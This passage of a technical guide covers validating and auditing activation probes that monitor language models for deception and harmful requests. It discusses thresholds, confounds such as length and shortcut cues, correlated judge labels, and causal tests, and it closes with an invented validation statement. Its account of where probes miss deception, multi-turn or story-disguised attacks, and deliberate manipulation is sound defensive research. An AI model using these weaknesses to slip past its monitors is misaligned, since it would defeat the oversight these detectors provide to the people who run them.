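Hotelling's $T^2$ is large when a sample lies unusually far from the training mean along the model's components, and the residual $Q$ is large when the sample varies in ways that the components don't describe. Suppose the training data have mean zero and the model keeps one component, along the first coordinate, with a variance of 4. A sample at $(8,0)$ has a $T^2$ of $8^2/4 = 16$ and a $Q$ of 0, while a sample at $(0,3)$ has a $T^2$ of 0 and a $Q$ of $3^2 = 9$. A probe that uses only the first coordinate would give the second sample the same score as an average training sample.

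The limits for both distances should come from samples that were not used to fit the components. With 100 responses and 99 components, every training response would have a $Q$ of zero, and any new response would look like an outlier by comparison.

Some chemometricians build the whole classifier from distances like these. Rodionova and colleagues (2016) argue in *Discriminant analysis is an inappropriate method of authentication* that discriminant methods such as PLS-DA are poor at deciding whether an object matches its label. A discriminant model learns a boundary between the classes in its training data, so it cannot properly classify a sample from outside them. A model trained to tell olive oil from sunflower oil, for example, has to label hazelnut oil as one or the other.

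They compare PLS-DA with DD-SIMCA, short for data-driven soft independent modelling of class analogy, which models only the genuine product. In the notation above, it accepts a sample if

$$N_T\frac{T^2}{T_0^2}+N_Q\frac{Q}{Q_0} \le \chi^2_{1-\alpha}(N_T+N_Q)$$

where $T_0^2$ and $Q_0$ are the typical distances of genuine samples, $N_T$ and $N_Q$ describe how much those distances vary, and $\chi^2_{1-\alpha}$ is the point that a chi-squared variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The model rejects a share $\alpha$ of genuine samples by design. It needs no examples of counterfeits, which is its great advantage when nobody knows what the next counterfeit will contain.

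A one-class model of honesty would not need examples of every lie a future model might tell, which nobody can collect. But it would probably flag novelty far more often than deception, because honest responses vary much more than samples of pure olive oil do. They include poems, proofs, apologies and computer code, and a truthful answer on a new subject could easily have a large $Q$.

$T^2$ could also miss deception that a probe would catch. Suppose honest responses vary normally along 30 components, and deception moves a response by two standard deviations along one of them. A probe that reads that component has an AUROC of 0.92. $T^2$ sums the squared standardized scores on all 30 components, so for honest responses it averages 30 with a standard deviation of 7.7. Deception raises that average by only 4, which gives $T^2$ an AUROC of about 0.63.

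None of the probe studies above tests $T^2$ and $Q$ limits on deception, so the case for using them here rests on spectroscopy. It would be sensible to keep the probe and add the limits as a warning. The probe has not been shown to be reliable on responses beyond the limits, so a language-model judge or a person could examine those instead. This might catch some of the cases where probes rank lies below honest responses on new data. It would not catch a new kind of deception whose activations look ordinary. A response beyond the limits would also still be far more likely to be honest than deceptive.

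### Thresholds in deployed harm probes

Developers already use probes to detect harmful requests, and their results show how thresholds behave on real traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data:

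$$\frac{\sum_i w_i E_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $E_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. A one-point increase in the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as a ten-point increase in the rate of missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because real attacks are very rare. They also deliberately used validation data that differed from the test data, so the results include the effect of applying a threshold under new conditions.

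The hardest change for the probes was prompt length. They were trained on short prompts and tested on prompts that included whole codebases. Prompts in the harmless set averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
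| Sum of the highest scores from 20 separate readouts | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The false alarms in the table are on ordinary traffic. Averaging fails because an attack of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 carries only 1/9,000 of the weight, so it hardly moves the average. Taking the maximum fails because a longer prompt has more chances to raise a false alarm, so no single threshold can suit both short and long prompts. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time.

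Kramár and colleagues selected the probe in the last row for further experiments. It performed well on long inputs, but it still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story. A probe whose threshold suits one change in the data can therefore still fail under another.

Using two thresholds eases the trade-off. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

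Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model. The final score is a weighted sum of the two classifiers' scores. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

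The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so it is slightly above the false-positive rate. Suppose that one query in 10,000 is harmful and the system catches 90% of them. Out of a million queries, it would refuse 500, of which 90 would be harmful, so 18% of its refusals would be correct. That is about 20 times the 0.9% in the earlier example, but most refusals would still be mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for an earlier published system. But their own reimplementation of that earlier generation refused 0.073% of production queries, and two of their intermediate systems refused 0.038% and 0.036%, so the final system improved mainly by using less computation and allowing fewer successful attacks.

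They also used a threshold set on one dataset with another without causing trouble. They set the classifier behind the 0.038% figure to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it refused less than half that share in production. This classifier reads text instead of activations, but any detector's false-positive rate can change between datasets, and it could equally have risen. An overall rate can also hide differences between users. When set to the 0.1% rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so its errors would affect scientists more than other users.

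Developers of these systems can collect thousands of attempted attacks and check whether the model's answers are harmful, so they can measure recall as well as false alarms. A deception team can measure false alarms on ordinary traffic just as easily, but its estimate of recall is limited by the quality of its labelled examples of lying.

### A threshold for the invented dataset

The invented dataset is too small to set a 1% threshold, so the team should collect several thousand responses from ordinary coding sessions like those the detector will monitor. If $n$ responses are independent and the target rate is $F$, about $nF$ will score above the threshold, and the relative uncertainty in the rate will be roughly $1/\sqrt{nF}$. With 10,000 responses, this is 10% for a target of 1% and 32% for a target of 0.1%.

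If even one in 200 of these responses were deceptive and scored in the top 1%, they would make up half of that group. The team should therefore read the highest-scoring responses before it sets the threshold.

The threshold should then be stored with everything that affects the scores. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, an entry in the contest, keeps the scaling statistics, weights, intercept and threshold in a single file. If someone later changes how the detector scales or averages activations, the old threshold no longer applies.

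When the model changes, the team can run a stored set of texts through both versions and compare the scores. If the scores have only shifted, it can reset the threshold on new honest responses, but it should also check recall on labelled deceptive responses from the updated model. Between updates, it can track the share of responses flagged each day. If the detector normally flags 1% of responses, 10,000 independent responses should produce about 100 flags, give or take 10. A day with 200 flags suggests the scores have risen or the traffic has changed. A day with 20 flags is easier to overlook and may be worse, because the detector could be missing most deceptive responses.

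## Auditing a finished detector

The person who approves a detector may have had no part in building it. Chemical regulators are often in this position when they assess models that predict a substance's properties, such as toxicity, from its molecular structure. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) gives them a checklist on which they mark each item as fulfilled, not fulfilled, not documented or not applicable. The "not documented" option prevents them from recording a missing test as a successful one. The framework also calls for a new assessment whenever someone wants to use the model for a different purpose.

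An auditor of probes can work in a similar way. The list starts with documents because they may make it unnecessary to rerun anything.

| | Request | Result that counts against the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The written claim and the labelling rules | The claim concerns what the model does, but the labels describe what users ask |
| 2 | A random sample of responses for people to relabel without seeing the scores | Label errors are about as common as the detector's apparent errors |
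| 3 | Scores for length, word counts and a strong text judge on the same responses | One of them does as well as the detector |
| 4 | A record of everything the team tried | The team used test results to choose the layer, comparator or threshold |
| 5 | A rerun that keeps related responses in one fold | AUROC drops clearly |
| 6 | A rerun of the whole analysis on shuffled labels | Shuffled AUROCs average well above 0.5 or often reach the real one |
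| 7 | A rerun without a suspected cue, and one without random text of the same length | Only the loss of the cue lowers AUROC |
| 8 | Separate results for each external dataset | AUROC is near or below 0.5 on data like those in the intended use |
| 9 | Recall and false-positive rate at the frozen threshold | Recall is too low at an affordable false-positive rate |
| 10 | An intervention test, if the team claims that the model uses the probe's direction | Random directions have as much effect |

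Removing a cue can settle whether a detector depends on it. The forum post *Probing is not enough* describes a probe meant to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. Removing one tag from the prompt lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50, while removing a random stretch of text of the same length made little difference.

A smaller drop is harder to interpret. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that the probes' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38 when researchers removed text that revealed sandbagging, sycophancy or bias. Such a probe may still work when that text is present, but a monitor that reads the text might do just as well.

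### Eleven gates and 60 cells

In *Latent Safety Probes*, a November 2026 paper, Fujitsu researchers audited their own probes and published the faults they found. The probes mainly estimated whether a request was harmful and whether the model would refuse it.

The researchers used five scenarios: prompts framed as evaluations or as real use, jailbreak templates, changes of persona, users who press the model to agree with them, and requests that mix languages. Each scenario had 12 cells, or combinations of model and random seed. Three chat models had three seeds each, while Gemma 3 12B and two base models had one each. In every cell, they subtracted a comparator's AUROC from the probe's. The probes beat the comparator in 25 of the 60 cells, tied in 13 and did worse in 22. The average difference was only +0.027, but the scenario averages ranged from +0.385 to −0.241.

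The researchers also set eleven requirements, which they call gates.

| Gate | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples represent the intended concept | Partial: 4 of 22 checks failed |
| Layer | The chosen layer is in the middle or later part of the model | Pass |
| Shortcut | Paraphrasing lowers AUROC by less than 15 points | Pass |
| Transfer | AUROC is at least 0.75 on new categories of harm | Pass |
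| Length control | Matching lengths changes AUROC by at most 5 points, or the analysis adjusts for length | Partial |
| Natural distribution | AUROC is at least 0.70 on real conversations | Partial: 4 of 8 benchmarks run |
| Input only | The probe beats a classifier on the input embeddings by at least 10 points | Pass |
| Permutation null | Shuffled labels give an AUROC of 0.45–0.55 | Pass |
| Obfuscation | No threshold | Reported only |
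| Triangulation | Three intervention methods agree | Fail on all four chat models |
| Specificity | Removing the direction preserves other abilities | Partial: Llama passed, Qwen3 failed |

The first eight gates concern prediction, and five passed. An auditor should check what each pass covered. In the evaluation scenario, item numbers in the text around each request correlated with the labels. The shortcut test paraphrased the requests but left the surrounding text unchanged, so a probe could rely on the numbers and still pass. The input-only gate passed because the probes had a large enough lead in most cells, but not all.

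### How the comparator changed the conclusion

The probes did best in the evaluation scenario, where they led in all 12 cells, by about 0.4 on average. The comparator was a set of 16 text patterns that match refusals. On the chat models its AUROC was 0.312–0.487, worse than chance. Reversing its scores would have raised this to 0.513–0.688 and reduced the probes' lead.

The researchers also compared the probes with safety judges, which are language models trained to recognise harmful text. This time they evaluated harmful requests and unsafe responses separately. The table shows the probes' lead in AUROC.

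| Comparator | Harmful requests | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score from three judges | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| Best single judge | +0.018 | −0.010 |

The large lead over the refusal patterns therefore does not show that the probes outperform a good judge. The two also can't be called equal, because the intervals for individual comparisons typically extended about 0.04 in each direction. The researchers picked the best judge for each target after seeing the results, which favours the judges, but they also picked the best of three probe methods for each model this way, which favours the probes.

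A probe that only matches a judge could still be worth using because it is faster. In a separate timing test, running the prompt through the model took about 1.2% of the time needed to generate a response and judge it.

A comparator AUROC far below 0.5 can also indicate a software error. When the researchers tested a larger judge, they accidentally reversed its scores. On Qwen3-8B, this made the judge's AUROC appear to be 0.150 and the probe's lead 0.818. After they corrected the sign, the judge's AUROC was 0.938 and the probe's lead was 0.030.

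### Length, repeated requests and disputed labels

In the persona scenario, the probes outperformed the original comparator by an average of 0.204. The researchers then tried a classifier that used only response length.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.583 | 0.655 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.665 | 0.640 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.548 | 0.710 |

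Only the Mistral probe predicted the label better than length did. In the Llama data, length almost determined the label, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a probe had detected anything other than length.

Besides the numbering fault, the evaluation scenario had only 700 distinct requests in its 1,000 rows per model. When the researchers trained probes directly on response labels, they split the data by row, so the same request could appear in both training and test data.

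In the sycophancy scenario, the labels were doubtful. Two general-purpose judges agreed fairly well with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.80) but poorly with a specialised safety judge (0.24 and 0.28). An earlier draft reported agreement with human labels, but the researchers withdrew those figures because they could not recover the completed label sheets.

### The repaired study

After submitting the paper, the researchers ran a new study of the evaluation scenario. They gave every item the same number and kept repeated requests in one fold. They trained new logistic regression probes to predict whether the model's response would be unsafe, using the last token of the prompt at a fixed layer, and chose the penalty within the training folds. A response counted as unsafe if at least three of four judge models voted that it was.

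| Model | Unsafe responses in 1,000 | AUROC (95% interval) | AUROC within harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 0.983 (0.967–0.995) | 0.973 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 0.889 (0.807–0.947) | 0.850 |
| Mistral 7B | 174 | 0.899 (0.859–0.932) | 0.810 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52 | 0.938 (0.904–0.966) | 0.898 |

The last column is the best evidence that the probes predict behaviour. Half of the 1,000 requests were harmful. Suppose all 49 of Llama's unsafe responses followed harmful requests. A score that only identified harmful requests would rank these 49 above the 500 responses to harmless requests and tie them with the other 451, for an AUROC of

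$$\frac{500+0.5\times451}{951}\approx0.76$$

Among harmful requests, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.5. Llama's probe reached 0.973, so it could predict which harmful requests would get an unsafe response.

The researchers also trained probes to recognise harmful requests, froze them, and tested them on 800 prompts from another dataset with its own labels. The probes' AUROC was 0.873–0.886 across the four models, compared with 0.607 for a frozen classifier based on word counts, so they had learned more than the vocabulary of the original data. But word counts are a weak baseline, and an auditor should also compare the probes with a safety judge on the same 800 prompts.

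### Remaining doubts

The repair removes the numbering cue and the exact repeats across folds. The probes also produce their scores before the response exists, so the scores cannot measure its length directly, although they might predict it.

Near-copies of a request could still fall in different folds. Three of the models gave only 42–52 unsafe responses each. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from retraining the probes. The external labels describe requests, so the study does not show whether the probes can predict unsafe responses on external data. It also does not show that the new probes can withstand deliberate manipulation, which the original probes could not.

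The most serious doubt is about the labels, because judge models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21. By the formula used earlier for responses that share a scenario, the ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. On safety data, the figure was 2.9. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that nine judges were equivalent to 2.0–2.4 independent ones.

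Five of the judges that Hossain and colleagues tested on safety data had an error correlation of 0.29. If the same correlation applied to the four judges in the repaired study, they would count as about two:

$$\frac{4}{1+3\times0.29}\approx2.1$$

More accurate judges may not solve the problem. Three leading models from different companies were 91–93% accurate on general data, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

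Mistakes that a probe shares with the judges raise its measured accuracy, so an auditor could have people label a sample of responses independently. Since unsafe responses are rare, the sample should include extra responses that the judges called unsafe or disagreed about.

### Prediction and causation

A probe can predict a model's behaviour from a direction that the model does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that later layers may not use information that a probe can find in an earlier one.

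Emneby, Yocum and Allen demonstrated this in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), using people's birth years in Llama 2 7B. They fitted linear regression probes with and without an L2 penalty. Then, for pairs of people, they replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the other person's. If the model uses that direction, the decade of birth it predicts for the first person should move towards the second person's. For comparison, they trained a direction specifically to make these swaps work.

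| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error in the decade after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Both columns show mean squared errors, but in different units. With no swap, the error in the last column would also be 13.7, so the probe that fitted best had no useful effect on the model's answer.

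On new birth-year data, the unpenalised probe predicted worse than the penalised one, which would have been a warning. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the penalised one. Interventions along its direction still had almost no effect, so predictive tests alone could not have revealed the problem.

The weight that regression gives to each principal component explains why this happens:

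$$w=\frac{c}{v+\lambda/n}$$

Here $c$ is the component's covariance with the target and $v$ is its variance. Without a penalty, a component with $c=0.001$ and $v=0.0001$ gets a weight of 10, while one with $c=v=1$ gets a weight of 1. Setting $\lambda/n=0.1$ changes these weights to 0.01 and 0.91. However, too heavy a penalty made the swaps on Llama less effective again. Emneby and colleagues also studied only continuous targets, not classes such as honest and deceptive.

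Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe on a model they had instructed to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then removed some of them and counted how many true-or-false answers changed. Removing features important to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13–27% of answers. Removing the same number of features changed about 6% of answers when the features were important only to the probe, and 1% when they were random. Most changes were from "true" to "false" regardless of the facts, so the intervention affected the answer without making the model more honest.

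An intervention test adds evidence about whether a direction affects behaviour. It should include random directions as a control and a direction with a known effect as a check on the test itself. In *Probing is not enough*, removing a known refusal direction reduced the refusal rate from 0.79 to 0.47, while removing a random direction changed it by only 0.02.

The triangulation gate in *Latent Safety Probes* shows why the second check matters. The gate required three intervention methods to agree on which prompts they affected most. All four chat models failed it, even though refusal changed by 70.8 percentage points on Llama and 45.8 on Gemma in a separate analysis. The gate may be too strict, so these failures do not show that the models don't use the probes' directions.

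Builders of a monitor need an intervention test if they claim that the model uses the probe's direction, or if they plan to change the model's behaviour by altering activations along that direction. They do not need causal evidence if they claim only that the monitor predicts behaviour. The OECD likewise asks for a mechanistic interpretation only "if possible".

### A model validation statement

Camacho recommends reporting a validation's limits along with its baselines and uncertainty. The FDA's *Development and Submission of Near Infrared Analytical Procedures* (2021), which is for drug makers that use near-infrared methods, groups the information to submit under procedure, development and validation, and has a section on managing later changes. The statement below combines these ideas with the OECD's four marks. It continues the example in which nested cross-validation gave an AUROC of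 0.62, and all its figures are invented.

| Item | Entry | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Flag one model version's false reports about its own work, for a person to review | Fulfilled |
| Target | Answers that contradict the work record in the prompt; excludes true but misleading answers | Fulfilled |
| Data | 200 responses to 50 scenarios, all by one team; each record appears with both a true and a false answer | Fulfilled |
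| Labels | Taken from the work record; two people relabelled 60 responses without seeing the scores and changed one label | Fulfilled |
| Detector | Logistic regression on layer 31, averaged over the response; one file stores the scaling, weights and threshold | Fulfilled |
| Internal validation | AUROC 0.62 (95% interval 0.54–0.70), with scenarios kept together | Fulfilled |
| Chance | $p=0.005$ from 999 shuffles within scenarios, repeating every choice of settings | Fulfilled |
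| Comparators | AUROC 0.51 for length, 0.50 for word counts and 0.96 for a judge that reads the record and the answer | Not fulfilled: the judge does better |
| External validation | AUROC 0.58 (0.50–0.66) on 50 scenarios by a second team | Not fulfilled: the result could be chance |
| Threshold | Set on 10,000 ordinary responses; flags 104 of another 10,000 and catches 2 of the second team's 100 false answers | Not fulfilled: recall is too low |
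| Expected flags | If 1 report in 1,000 is false, about 0.2% of flags are correct | Not fulfilled |
| Causal evidence | No causal claim and no intervention test | Not applicable |
| Other conditions | No tests on retrained models or against deliberate manipulation | Not documented |
| Changes that require a new statement | A new model version, prompt template, layer, scaling or threshold | Fulfilled |
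| Conclusion | The activations probably contain a weak signal, but the detector is not fit for this purpose. Use the judge where the work record is available. | Do not deploy |
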